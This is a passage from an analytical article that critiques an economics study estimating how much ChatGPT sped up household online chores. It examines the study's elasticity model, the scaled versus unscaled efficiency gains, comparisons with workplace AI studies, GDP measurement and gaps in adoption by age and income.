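Economists call these numbers elasticities. Productive browsing has an elasticity below 1, which means it grows proportionally less than total time online and is therefore a time necessity. Leisure browsing grows proportionally more, which makes it a time luxury.

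Productive browsing is only just a necessity, though, with an elasticity of 0.931. Productive sites already take up more than half of browsing time, so they would still get the largest part of any extra time. Schubert writes in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that households with extra time would rather watch more Netflix than do more chores online, which is true only in the sense that leisure browsing would grow by a larger percentage. For the example household, an extra hour online would consist of about 31 minutes on productive sites, 18 on mixed-use sites and 12 on leisure sites.

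The rain estimates also have weaknesses. The economists adjust for age, income and date but not for place, so they compare rainy cities with dry ones as well as rainy quarters with dry ones. People in Seattle may use the internet differently from people in Phoenix for reasons unrelated to the weather. Rain could also change what people do online, not just how long they spend there, for instance if they order groceries online instead of driving to the shop. That would make productive browsing look more responsive to extra time than it is, and so overstate the efficiency gain.

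The size of the change is also a problem. A wet quarter probably alters people's browsing modestly, but the economists apply the same elasticities to a household whose leisure browsing has grown four and a half times. The rain data don't show how people behave after such a large change.

### How the economists get 176%

When another hour online becomes less valuable, time on both kinds of site rises, but by different amounts. The economists use the rise in leisure browsing to work out how much productive browsing should have risen with it. Combining the equations for leisure and productive time removes ω, which nobody can observe, and leaves:

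(1 − ηₚ) × ln(1 + δ) = (ηₚ ÷ ηₗ) × (log change in leisure time) − (log change in productive time)

The efficiency gain is δ (delta), so a δ of 1 means that chores go twice as fast. In the model, the ratio of the two ηs equals the ratio of the two rain elasticities. The study's estimates of ChatGPT's effect supply the other numbers, 1.512 for leisure and 0.011 for productive time:

- Ratio of elasticities: 0.931 ÷ 1.374 = 0.6776
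- Expected rise in productive time: 0.6776 × 1.512 = 1.0245
- Expected rise minus actual rise: 1.0245 − 0.011 = 1.0135
- Converted from logarithms: e^1.0135 − 1 = 1.755, or 176%

In the example household, leisure browsing rose from 60 to 272 hours a year. By this calculation, productive browsing should have risen from 220 hours to about 613 without any gain in efficiency, but it rose to only 222. The expected time is 2.76 times the actual time, or 176% more, which gives the top of the range.

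The expected figure is hard to believe because it implies that if a family without ChatGPT began watching four more hours of video a week, it would also spend seven and a half more hours on coursework, shopping and taxes. Most of the "missing" browsing is time that few families would have spent.

Aguiar and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for young men, with much smaller numbers:

| | Young men's recreational computing | Adopters' productive browsing |
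|---|---|---|
| Activity used for comparison | Eating, sleeping and personal care | Leisure browsing |
| Change in that activity | +6.7% | +151 log points |
| Ratio of elasticities | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Expected change | +22% | +102 log points |
| Actual change | +60% | +1 log point |
| Gap between actual and expected | +38 points | −101 log points |

The gaps have opposite signs because better technology increases the time people spend on an activity when its η is above 1 and reduces it when η is below 1.

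The comparison activity matters because the method assumes that it did not become better or more appealing. Aguiar and colleagues chose eating, sleeping and personal care for their main estimate because these activities change slowly. When they used all other leisure instead, their figure rose from 38% to 60%. Blank and colleagues use leisure browsing, which is a riskier choice. If exposed households browsed more for fun because their children had become old enough for online games, the calculation would count the extra browsing as a gain in the efficiency of chores.

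The answer is much different if the calculation starts from the rise in total browsing. The example household's browsing grows from 400 to 588 hours, so by the rain estimates its productive browsing should have grown by 43%. The gap between expected and actual time would then be 42% instead of 176%. Leisure browsing would have grown far more than the rain estimates predict, which suggests that something other than extra time online made it more appealing.

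The choice of elasticities also affects the estimated productivity gain, but less. An alternative method in the paper's appendix, based on shares of browsing time, gives a leisure elasticity of 1.20, which would raise the estimate from 176% to about 219%. Without the rain instrument, the elasticities are 0.991 and 1.130, and the estimate would be about 272%.

### How the economists get 76%

The calculation so far assumes that ChatGPT does not improve leisure. The economists consider this too strong, since people can also ask ChatGPT what to watch or how to get past a level in a game. They therefore assume that leisure becomes more efficient by a fraction ψ (psi) of the efficiency gain in chores. If ψ is 0.5 and chores become 100% more efficient, leisure becomes 50% more efficient.

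Faster chores then account for less of the shift towards leisure, because some of it comes from improvements in leisure itself. How much less depends on the levels of ηₚ and ηₗ, but the rain estimates give only their ratio. To set the levels, the economists have to assume a value for η̄, the average η across all browsing. They then multiply η̄ by 0.931 to get ηₚ and by 1.374 to get ηₗ.

The economists choose the limits for η̄ so that faster chores reduce the time spent on chores and better leisure increases the time spent on leisure. This requires an ηₚ below 1 and an ηₗ above 1, so η̄ must lie between about 0.73 and 1.07. An elasticity below 1 in the rain data isn't enough to show that ηₚ is below 1. They infer this partly from the finding that productive browsing did not rise after adoption, so the same uncertain estimate supports both the model's assumptions and its result.

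The lower limit happens to match the average that Aguiar and colleagues found for leisure activities, but they described their figure as "a rough guide rather than a firm estimate". Their average also covers sleep, television and socializing, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to browsing. Blank and colleagues use the midpoint, 0.9, which they call a pragmatic choice.

Their results for different assumptions are:

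| Average η | Leisure gains nothing (ψ = 0) | A quarter as much (ψ = 0.25) | Half as much (ψ = 0.5) | As much as chores (ψ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 176% | 174% | 174% | 174% |
| 0.90 | 176% | 85% | 76% | 66% |
| 1.00 | 176% | 34% | 29% | 24% |
| 1.07 | 176% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The published range of 76% to 176% comes from the first three results in the second row. It reflects different assumptions about how much ChatGPT improves leisure and does not include statistical error. An average η of 1.0 is as defensible as 0.9 and would give a range of 29% to 176%.

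At the midpoint, where ψ is 0.5, better leisure accounts for 0.451 of the total 1.0135 log units and faster chores account for 0.563. Converted from logarithms, 0.563 is a 76% gain.

The top of the range, 176%, depends on leisure gaining nothing. If leisure gains one hundredth as much as chores do (ψ = 0.01), solving the economists' equation gives about 133%. The drop is this large because the model's gain for chores is so big before scaling that a hundredth of it almost triples the quality of leisure.

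The economists chose their values of ψ by comparing the shares of activity on leisure and productive sites that ChatGPT could replace. These shares are 17.7% for leisure sites and 50.7% for productive sites, a ratio of 0.35, but the economists wrote 0.117 instead of 0.177 and got about 0.23. Correcting the error has little effect on the results. They let ψ go up to roughly double the ratio, so the correction raises its upper limit from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the bottom of the range from 76% to about 71%.

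### Scaled and unscaled gains

All the percentages in that table are scaled efficiency gains, because the left side of the economists' equation is the gain in efficiency, ln(1 + δ), multiplied by (1 − ηₚ). To recover the gain itself, you have to divide by (1 − ηₚ) before converting from logarithms.

At the midpoint, ηₚ is 0.931 × 0.9, or 0.838, so 1 − ηₚ is 0.162. For the top of the range:

ln(1 + δ) = 1.0135 ÷ 0.1621 = 6.25, so 1 + δ ≈ 519

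In the model, ChatGPT would have to make productive browsing about 519 times as efficient, cutting an hour of chores to 7 seconds. At the bottom of the range, dividing 0.563 by 0.1621 gives 3.47, which means a gain of about 32 times. An hour of chores would then take just under two minutes, and online leisure would have to become about 17 times as good.

Blank and colleagues don't publish these unscaled figures, but they follow directly from the equation and the assumptions in the table. The same step for every entry gives:

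| Average η | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.25 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 24 times | 23 times | 23 times | 23 times |
| 0.90 | 519 times | 45 times | 32 times | 23 times |
| 1.00 | 2.4 million times | 67 times | 39 times | 23 times |
| 1.07 | a number with 115 digits | 88 times | 45 times | 23 times |

The last column shows why the scaled percentages are easy to misread. The efficiency gain is 23 times in every row, but the scaled figures are 174%, 66%, 24% and 1.2%, so even the smallest number in the economists' table describes a very large gain. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert writes that the right assumptions are debatable but "almost always imply very large efficiency gains". That is correct for the unscaled gains, but the scaled ones go down to about 1%.

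The gains have to be this large because, at the economists' midpoint, faster chores barely reduce the time people spend on them. If chores become twice as fast and the value of an hour online stays the same, the household does almost twice as many chores, so its productive time falls by only 11%. To shrink productive browsing to 1/2.76 of the expected time, efficiency has to double about nine times, roughly a 512-fold increase.

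The rain estimates rule out an ηₚ of zero, the one case in which the scaled and unscaled gains would be equal and 176% could be the actual efficiency gain. If ηₚ were zero, a household would have a fixed list of chores and do no more of them when they became faster, so all the missing time would be time saved. It also wouldn't do more chores online when it rained, but the estimates show that productive browsing rises almost in proportion to total browsing.

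The distinction between scaled and unscaled gains mattered much less for Aguiar and colleagues. They found a scaled gain for recreational computing of 2.9% a year, and separately estimated an unscaled gain of 3.6% a year from falling prices of games and computers. Together these imply an η of 1.81, so converting their scaled gain to an unscaled one would mean dividing by 0.81. Blank and colleagues have to divide by 0.16, and they have no separate estimate to show whether their η is realistic.

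The claim that ChatGPT users became "76% to 176% more efficient" therefore misdescribes the calculation. The 176% figure means that adopters spent 64% less time on productive browsing than their leisure browsing would predict. The 76% figure means that faster chores account for a 43% shortfall, and better leisure explains the rest of the 64% gap. Neither figure means that a task that used to take an hour now takes 22 or 34 minutes.

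This confusion began in the paper itself, not with journalists or university press offices. In their introduction, Blank and colleagues describe the range as an efficiency gain for adopters and say that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks. They don't use the word "scaled" until they present the model, and even there they compare the scaled figures directly with time savings in workplace experiments.

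The unscaled gains are too large to be true. In the economists' best example, someone with a leaking tap might once have spent 20 to 30 minutes on plumbing forums and videos, and can now get instructions from ChatGPT in under two minutes. That is a gain of 10 to 15 times or a little more, for a task that suits a chatbot unusually well. Yet even the smallest gain in the unscaled table is 23 times, and that is supposed to be an average over all productive browsing, including reading course materials and paying for groceries.

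The exposure scores suggest a rough ceiling on the gain. About half of the activity on productive sites (50.7%) is of a kind that ChatGPT could at least partly replace. If ChatGPT did all of it instantly, a household with the same mix of chores would still need 49.3% of its old time for the rest, so its efficiency would slightly more than double, a gain of 103%. Households could gain more than this if they adopted ChatGPT because it suited their browsing, or if they switched to chores it does well. But neither possibility comes close to explaining a gain of 23 times, let alone 519.

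Low adoption is also evidence against such gains. In the model, a household adopts ChatGPT if the tool would save more time on chores than it takes to learn. If ChatGPT turned an hour of chores into seconds, almost every household would quickly save more time than it spent learning the tool, but 84% had not visited the site on their tracked computer by the end of 2024. Some of them used it on phones, and others may not have known what it could do.

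The estimated rise in leisure browsing is the most likely source of the problem, so these results don't prove that the model is useless. The 95% interval for that rise starts at about 11%. If leisure browsing rose by only that much and productive browsing still didn't change, the model would give a scaled gain of 6% and an actual gain of about 45%, which is believable. But an effect of that size would be very hard to detect in this study. At the midpoint, even a true doubling of efficiency would produce a scaled gain of only 12%, much smaller than the margin of error on productive browsing.

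### Missing error margins and unseen results

The economists give no confidence intervals for their efficiency figures. They could estimate the uncertainty as Aguiar and colleagues did, by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data. That gave Aguiar and colleagues a standard error of 14.8 percentage points on their 38.3% estimate.

A rough calculation puts the 95% interval around the 176% figure at between a loss of about a third and a gain of more than 1,000%, if the errors in the leisure and productive estimates are unrelated. The errors probably tend to go in the same direction, since a household that uses its laptop more tends to do more of everything on it, and this would narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5, it would run from about 2% to 640%. These intervals are for the scaled gain and don't account for errors in the rain estimates or doubts about the instrument.

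In the model, efficiency means output per hour, but the data contain only hours, so even more precise estimates of browsing time wouldn't show what the households accomplished. Suppose a mother asks ChatGPT whether her daughter qualifies for a student grant, gets a wrong answer and stops looking. Her productive browsing is shorter than it would have been, and the economists' method treats this the same as a correct answer that saved her an evening. It also treats a student who hands in ChatGPT's essay the same as one who uses ChatGPT to understand the subject faster.

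Quality could also bias the result in the other direction. If a household spends as long as before planning a holiday but gets a better and cheaper trip, the economists would count that gain only if the household's leisure browsing also rose. To measure output directly, researchers would have to give people household tasks, let some of them use ChatGPT, and check both how long they took and how good the results were.

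## How the home estimate compares with gains at work and other measures of value

Researchers have run similar experiments with work tasks. Blank and colleagues compare their range of 76% to 176% for gains at home with four workplace results from 2023, and conclude that the home gains are larger but "in a similar order of magnitudes". The 2023 results are now dated because they come from early tools such as GPT-4 and the first versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The household data are not much newer, since they end in December 2024.

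The four results also come in two different units. Three are reductions in the time a task took, and the customer-support result is an increase in output per hour. The same improvement looks smaller as a reduction in time. If a writer finishes a report in 36 minutes instead of 60, the time falls by 40%, but output per hour rises by 67%, because 60 ÷ 36 is 1.67. Converting everything gives:

| | Time per task | Output per hour |
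|---|---|---|
| Management consulting with GPT-4 | −25.1% | +34% |
| Customer support, novice agents | −25% | +34% |
| Professional writing with ChatGPT | −40% | +67% |
| Programming with GitHub Copilot | −55.8% | +126% |
| Home estimate, bottom of range | −43% | +76% |
| Home estimate, top of range | −64% | +176% |

On a common scale, the programming result is in the middle of the home range and the writing result is just below the range. Blank and colleagues don't make this conversion and describe the workplace gains as improvements of about 25% to 56%, which makes the home estimate look further ahead than it is.

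The overlap means little, though, because the home figures are scaled and the model's unscaled gains are far larger. The experiments also cover a narrower set of tasks. The consulting figure is for tasks that GPT-4 was good at, and the customer-support figure is for novices (the average agent gained about 14%). The home estimate is meant to be an average over everything adopters did on productive sites, including reading course pages and ordering groceries.

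### Why gains might be larger at home

Blank and colleagues offer three reasons for the larger home estimate. One is that people at home are usually amateurs. An accountant has a routine for tax questions and most households don't, so a chatbot can help them more. Workplace evidence supports this, though the differences can be small. Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed Korean workers for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* and found that those with 20 years' less experience saved about 1.9 percentage points more of their working time with AI.

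But many people at home are also inexperienced at using AI, and that inexperience doesn't always help. In the randomized experiment *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), participants who never used AI tools at work had a task completion rate 30 percentage points lower than those who used them a few times a week, and took an estimated 35 minutes longer. The two groups probably differed in other ways too.

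Another possible reason the home estimate is larger than the workplace estimates is that households whose browsing suited ChatGPT gained more from it than other adopters did. If so, the estimate is a poor guide to the average adopter's gain, and a worse one to what other households would gain by adopting it. But the workplace experiments also favoured AI by choosing tasks it could do, so this explains less of the difference than it seems to.

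Blank and colleagues think the most important reason is that one question to ChatGPT can replace a search across many websites. Their main example is the leaking tap, and they give similar figures for comparing products, adapting recipes, understanding symptoms and filling in government forms. All of these figures are illustrations, and nobody timed the tasks.

Even if the tap example is accurate, tasks like it would have to fill much of people's productive browsing time to produce the headline average. Suppose ChatGPT cut these tasks from 25 minutes to 2, and everything else on productive sites took as long as before. The tasks would then have had to fill 47% of productive browsing time to raise overall efficiency by 76%, and 69% to raise it by 176%. By the study's scores, ChatGPT could replace about 51% of the activity on productive sites, and some of that only partly. A 76% gain, the bottom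 of the range, would therefore require nearly all of the replaceable activity to speed up as much as the best example.

The two minutes also end when the instructions appear on the screen, before anyone has started the work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes a "stopwatch view" of time saved from a "ledger view". The stopwatch view compares how long a task takes with and without the tool. The ledger view compares the two ways of working up to the point where someone has used the result, so it includes time spent checking the answer and fixing mistakes.

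Suppose the repair itself takes 40 minutes, including a trip to buy a washer. The whole job used to take 65 minutes and now takes 42, so the family gets 55% more done per hour, compared with more than 1,000% if the repair is left out. If ChatGPT's instructions also lead to one more failure per five repairs than the forums' did, and each failure adds an hour, the average rises to 54 minutes and the gain falls to 20%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the estimated gain depends on when the timing stops.

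Lijo also has a mathematical model of checking. In it, someone who trusts an AI too much, by a factor of *m*, seems faster but loses this many minutes overall:

κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is 10 minutes and the father in Ohio acts as if errors were a third as common as they are, he loses 10 × (3 − 1 − 1.10), or about 9 of the 23 minutes he saved on research. Lijo's model is theoretical and he collected no new data on people, but the problem seems likely to be worse at home, where nobody reviews the work.

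### How much time workers save

Time saved over a whole working week is a better comparison for the home estimate, because both also include tasks that AI doesn't help with. The weekly savings at work are much smaller than those in the experiments.

The largest recent survey, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) from Northeastern University, covered 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. A third of the workers used AI for their jobs at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

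Someone who finishes 40 hours of work in 32 produces 25% more per hour. They would have to save about 17 hours to match even the low end of the home estimate. So most workers who use AI report gains well below those the household study attributes to ChatGPT in its first two years, even though the workers had much better models.

Lazer and colleagues surveyed an online panel that people chose to join and asked workers to guess how long their tasks would have taken without AI, but some of the patterns are still informative. Among AI users, 83% of those with formal employer training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. Workers aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to save time, ahead of those aged 18 to 24, whereas at home the youngest households were the most likely to have adopted ChatGPT.

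Suh and Oh, of the Bank of Korea, asked 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 how AI had changed the time they spent on particular tasks. Those who had used it in the past week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, though about half of them saved almost nothing. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis, which took 11.8% less time.

Suh and Oh also asked about output, which the household study couldn't observe. Time saved and change in output were almost uncorrelated (0.008), so people who saved more time did not tend to produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gains as leisure on the job. The household study gives a similar account of how people used their time, but the time saved at work was many times smaller. The correlation doesn't prove that workers relaxed, since some could have spent the time on tasks the survey didn't list.

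Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email* describes a randomized trial that did not rely on people's memories. The trial covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and randomly gave some of them access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook and Word. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, a 17% reduction. The average reduction among everyone offered access, including people who didn't use it, was 1.4 hours.

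The step from 1.4 hours to two uses the same kind of division as the household study. About 80% of the workers offered Copilot used it, so the division magnifies the effect, and any error in it, only slightly, whereas in the household study it multiplies both by 53. The Copilot trial doesn't give an overall productivity gain, because email is only one part of the job and its researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people did.

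In *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, Counts (2026) used Microsoft 365 logs from several large international companies to compare changes in activity among people who adopted AI with changes among others. Adopters who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased their productivity actions, such as creating content in Word, by 21.2%. Their communication actions rose by 7.1%, although they read and organized less email.

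These are counts of actions, and more actions could mean more finished work or more rounds of editing. People who use AI that often may also have had more to write in those months. A rise in productive activity at work looks like a sign of higher productivity, whereas in the household study the sign was that productive activity didn't rise.

Programming is the main area where recent workplace gains look as large as the home estimate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company and estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, they proposed about 77% more code changes than before they adopted AI, and 59% more per active day. Colleagues still have to review those changes, so the amount of finished software may have grown less.

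### Longer working days and less time out

Faster work doesn't necessarily leave people with more free time. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used 24-hour diaries from the American Time Use Survey, with a main sample of 124,385 respondents from 2004 to 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its tasks matched descriptions in AI patents, then compared working hours in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

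Weekly hours rose by 3.75 more for workers in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure than for those at the 25th. Over the full two decades, the same difference in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours a week, or about half that when the economists compared workers within the same occupation. They suggest that AI makes an extra hour of work more valuable and staff easier to monitor.

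The 3.75 hours is hard to believe as an effect of workers' own ChatGPT use. The diaries cover only the first year after its release, and early in 2024 just 20% of employed adults had ever used it for work. If use was 30 percentage points more common in the more exposed occupations, and users accounted for the whole difference, each user would have worked 12.5 extra hours a week. Pressure from employers could have lengthened the workday for non-users too, but so could changes unrelated to AI, such as the recovery from the pandemic.

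Other evidence on hours is mixed. ActivTrak, which sells workplace-monitoring software, published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, but busy people may be more likely to use AI. In the Copilot trial, which assigned access at random, users spent less time working outside regular hours. Microsoft's *New Future of Work* concludes that large studies have found no clear overall effect on hours worked.

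Jiang and colleagues' findings about leisure matter more for the household study. In exposed occupations, people cut back mainly on relaxing, socializing and travelling, and a larger share of their remaining leisure involved screens. If the households most exposed to ChatGPT through their browsing also tended to have jobs exposed to AI, some of their extra leisure on laptops could have replaced evenings out. Leisure browsing would then rise even if ChatGPT saved no time on chores. The household study can't check this because its records don't include occupations or offline time.

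Schoolwork is the activity that appears most often around ChatGPT visits, and an experiment gives a closer comparison for it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI spent as much time on a learning task as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and finding information. The students with AI access also learned more and enjoyed the work more.

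This agrees with the household study in one respect, since students became more productive without spending less time. But the benefit was better learning, and there is no evidence here that AI frees students' time for leisure.

### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods and services at the prices people pay for them. Unpaid work and the free version of a chatbot have no price. A $20 subscription adds $20 to spending, however much time it saves.

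As a result, a real gain at home can look like a loss in the national accounts. If the Ohio family pays a plumber $150 to fix a tap, the repair counts towards GDP, but it doesn't if the father fixes the tap just as well with ChatGPT's help. Coyle and colleagues warn that moving activity into the home this way can even lower official productivity figures. They also point out that households now have more paid work to take back. Eight categories of services people could also do themselves, including childcare and food services, grew from about 11% of US non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

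Saving time at home can also increase paid work, which official figures do count. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners, for example, reduced housework and helped many women move into paid jobs. Coyle and colleagues argue that economists should measure paid and unpaid work together because households decide on both at once. AI can also save households money, for instance by making prices easier to compare, and that affects how much paid work their members want to do.

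Economists often value home production by multiplying the hours it takes by the hourly cost of hiring someone to do it. On that basis, according to Coyle and colleagues, it is worth a substantial fraction of GDP. But the method works badly when chores get faster. Ten hours of chores at $20 an hour count as $200. If AI cuts them to five hours, they count as $100, even though the family has done the same things. Better data on household time would therefore need to come with a measure of what people got done.

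Time diaries could still help test the household study. Coyle and colleagues note that most of the detailed activities in the American Time Use Survey changed by about five minutes over the two decades before 2024. The household study's estimates imply about 35 more minutes of leisure browsing a day for the example household in the previous section. With 16% of households adopting, the average increase across all households would be five or six minutes a day within about two years. A change that large should be worth looking for in the 2024 diaries, at least in time spent on computers for fun.

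Google's ATLAS project compares what people ask its chatbot Gemini about with how Americans spend their time. Education, household management and services such as banking make up a larger share of Gemini conversations than of people's time, while cooking and housework make up a smaller share. This fits what the household study found around ChatGPT visits. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much time people save, which for a question about a tax form could be anything from none to an evening.

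### What people would want in return for giving it up

Another approach puts a money value on AI without measuring time. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average payment people would need.

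| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment | about $3 | about $11 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI, the value people get beyond what they pay for it, at $183 billion for July 2026. This total is the average monthly payment multiplied by the number of users and by 12. The number of users kept growing after March, but the average value per user fell slightly.

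These sums are far larger than what consumers pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that put the consumer surplus at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for four leading AI companies.

The average depends heavily on the 12% who refused even $500, the highest offer, in March 2026. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If everyone valued AI at the median instead, the annual total would be about $16 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the cap probably makes their total too low, since some people would have refused more than $500. But no one in the survey actually had to give anything up, and people can be careless when the money is hypothetical.

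The survey also covers more than household production. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and their valuations include any enjoyment they got from it. Frequency of use was the best predictor of how much people valued AI, and income was only weakly related. Older users valued it slightly more than younger users with similar habits.

Even so, the answers give a rough check on the home estimate. A household that used to spend 220 hours a year on productive sites and now does the same chores 76% more efficiently saves 95 hours a year, or about 8 a month. If a typical user saved that much, accepting $11 to give up AI for a month would mean valuing their time at less than $1.50 an hour. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the last month of the household data, the median was only 52 cents. People could use search engines or put off some chores for a month, but that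 would hardly explain such a low value for eight hours saved.

The average of $124.50 fits the home estimate more easily, since it comes to about $16 per hour saved. If gains at home were near 76%, most of them probably went to a minority of heavy users, much as a small share of workers report most of the hours saved on the job.

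## Why some households lag and whether they would gain as much

Older and poorer households could miss out on ChatGPT's benefits because fewer of them use it, or because those who use it gain less from it. Accounts of the study tend not to distinguish between the two. Stanford wrote that the young and high earners were "leveraging GenAI tools substantially faster", which could mean either. Blank and colleagues have good evidence that fewer older and poorer households adopted ChatGPT. Their evidence on how much each adopter gained is much weaker, and it suggests that poorer adopters gained more than richer ones.

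A group's average benefit is its adoption rate multiplied by the benefit per adopter. If ChatGPT saved every adopting household 50 hours a year, the adoption rates of late 2024 would give high-income households an average of about 10 hours and low-income households just under 7. Low-income adopters would have to save about 76 hours each for the two averages to be equal.

### Effects by income and age

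In the appendix to the March paper, Blank and colleagues repeat their main estimates for each income and age group. The brackets hold 95% intervals, which follow from the published t-statistics:

| Adopters | Households in sample | Leisure share (points) | Productive share (points) | Leisure time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 16,489 | +40.7 (+13 to +68) | −35.5 (−64 to −7) | 93 |
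| Middle income | 12,941 | +25.7 (+2 to +50) | −22.7 (−49 to +4) | 2.0 |
| High income | 13,456 | +29.6 (+5 to +54) | −12.8 (−38 to +12) | 1.8 |
| Young | 6,924 | +36.6 (−3 to +76) | −51.4 (−98 to −5) | 10.8 |
| Middle-aged | 20,260 | +33.4 (+16 to +50) | −30.5 (−50 to −11) | 3.4 |
| Older | 15,702 | +20.6 (−9 to +51) | +19.0 (−12 to +50) | 3.9 |

Leisure's share rose 11 points more among low-income adopters than among high-income ones, but the interval for that difference runs from −26 to +48. Poorer adopters may therefore have shifted towards leisure much more or much less than richer ones.

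The study estimates that low-income households' time on leisure sites rose 93-fold (4.53 in logarithms), with an interval from 7-fold to about 1,200-fold. A 93-fold rise would take a household from 60 hours a year on these sites to about 15 hours a day. The study also estimates that the same group's total browsing rose 23-fold, which would take a household from 400 hours a year to 9,200, more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

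Leisure time roughly doubled in the estimates for middle-income and high-income households, but neither estimate is distinguishable from no change. The headline estimate of a 4.5-fold rise overall therefore probably depends heavily on the low-income group, whose own estimate can't be right.

If the rain elasticities are the same for everyone, the scaled efficiency gain can also be calculated for each group. It is almost 790% for low-income adopters, 96% for middle-income ones and 99% for high-income ones. By age, it is about 2,350% for the young, 297% for the middle-aged and minus 75% for the old, which would mean that ChatGPT made older people much slower at their chores. Blank and colleagues don't publish this calculation. Its results show that the method is unreliable in groups of this size, so they don't indicate who gained most.

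The estimates are also least reliable for young households, which adopted ChatGPT most. They are the smallest group, and their first-stage F-statistic is only 11, barely above the usual minimum.

Older adopters' productive share did not fall detectably, and the difference from middle-aged adopters is about 50 points, with an interval from 13 to 86. With six groups and several outcomes, a difference like this will sometimes appear by chance, but older people may really have responded differently. For example, a retired woman who used to phone her bank and her doctor's office might find that ChatGPT can talk her through their websites. She would then do more chores online, which would benefit her but would count as a loss of efficiency in the study's model.

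### What earlier browsing explains

In the November 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues tried to account for the adoption gaps with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method best known from research on wage gaps. It separates differences in what two groups have from differences in how they respond to it. Young households might adopt more because they spent more time on sites that ChatGPT could replace, or because they were likelier to try ChatGPT at any given level of exposure. For young (Y) and old (O) households, the formula is:

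Gap = (X_Y − X_O) × β + X_O × (β_Y − β_O) + (X_Y − X_O) × (β_Y − β_O) + unexplained part

X is a group's average exposure. β is the number of points by which adoption rises as exposure goes from zero to 100%, and β without a letter is the average for all households. Before ChatGPT's release, exposure was 12.3% for young households and 10.4% for old ones. In mid-2024, β was 7.72 overall, 11.28 for the young and 5.65 for the old. That gives:

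- Higher exposure among the young: 0.019 × 7.72 = 0.15 points
- Stronger response among the young: 0.104 × 5.63 = 0.59 points
- The two combined: 0.019 × 5.63 = 0.11 points

These add up to 0.85 points. The whole gap was 6.8 points, so the decomposition explained about 13% of it. This was its best result for having ever used ChatGPT by age or income:

| Share of the gap explained | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2024 |
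|---|---|---|---|
| Income, ever used ChatGPT | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Age, ever used ChatGPT | 9% | 13% | 3% |
| Income, regular use | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Age, regular use | 19% | 24% | 15% |

The income gap is harder to explain by exposure, because rich and poor households had similar exposure (11.8% and 10.7%). By the end of 2024, an extra percentage point of exposure raised adoption by about a tenth of a point, so the difference in exposure would account for only about 0.1 points of the seven-point gap in adoption.

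Before ChatGPT came out, lagging households spent nearly as large a share of their browsing on sites it could replace as other households did, so they may have had nearly as much to gain from each hour online. But this measure is crude and leaves out Google entirely, and a finer one might show larger differences in need.

Older households responded less to exposure. The effect on ever trying ChatGPT was half as large as among young households, and the effect on regular use was 69% smaller. The first difference is only marginally significant, and its contribution to the age gap fell from 0.59 points in mid-2024 to 0.12 by the end of the year. The March paper leaves out this decomposition of the age gap.

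ChatGPT use differs much more by technical knowledge than by income. Blank and colleagues compared households that had visited Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with those that hadn't. By late 2024, the visitors were 24 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, more than three times the income gap. In mid-2024, they also responded nearly five times as strongly to exposure. Familiarity with technology may therefore matter more than income, although many programmers would also have encountered ChatGPT early through their jobs.

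### Awareness and other reasons for not using it

In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert argues that the households that lag probably already know about generative AI, since it is all over the news. The gaps still show no sign of closing, which he thinks might point to "more fundamental barriers to adoption". Stanford's account includes the further inference that older and lower-income people need help from policymakers.

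Awareness is too loosely defined to support this argument, because someone can have heard of ChatGPT many times without knowing that it can explain a letter from an insurer. A group that follows the same adoption curve a year late will stay behind for years, so a persistent gap isn't evidence of a barrier. Some households may also have looked at ChatGPT and reasonably decided that they don't need it.

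The study's own model has room for that last case. In it, a household adopts ChatGPT when

δ × z ≥ c

where z is the time it would otherwise spend on productive browsing, δ is the proportional gain in efficiency and c is the time it takes to learn the tool. Suppose ChatGPT makes chores 10% more efficient and takes six hours to learn. A family with 220 hours of productive browsing a year saves roughly 22 hours and should adopt. A retired couple with 40 hours saves four, and in the first year they are better off without it.

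This helps to sort the possible reasons for not using ChatGPT:

- **Access** explains little here, because every household in the panel had a computer and an internet connection.
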